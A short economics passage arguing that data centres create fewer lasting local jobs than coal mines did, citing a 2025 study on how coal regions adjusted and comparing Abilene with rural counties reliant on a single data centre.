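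Data centres offer towns fewer lasting jobs than coal mines did. Mines employed more than 7% of Britain's working-age men in 1900, and other trades filled the towns around them. A data centre needs many builders for a couple of years but rather few people afterwards. *Fickle Fossils* (2025) shows that when coal declined, coal regions that had more cities before industrialisation adjusted better. By that measure, Abilene, which was a city long before OpenAI arrived, is better placed than a rural county whose only large employer is a data centre.
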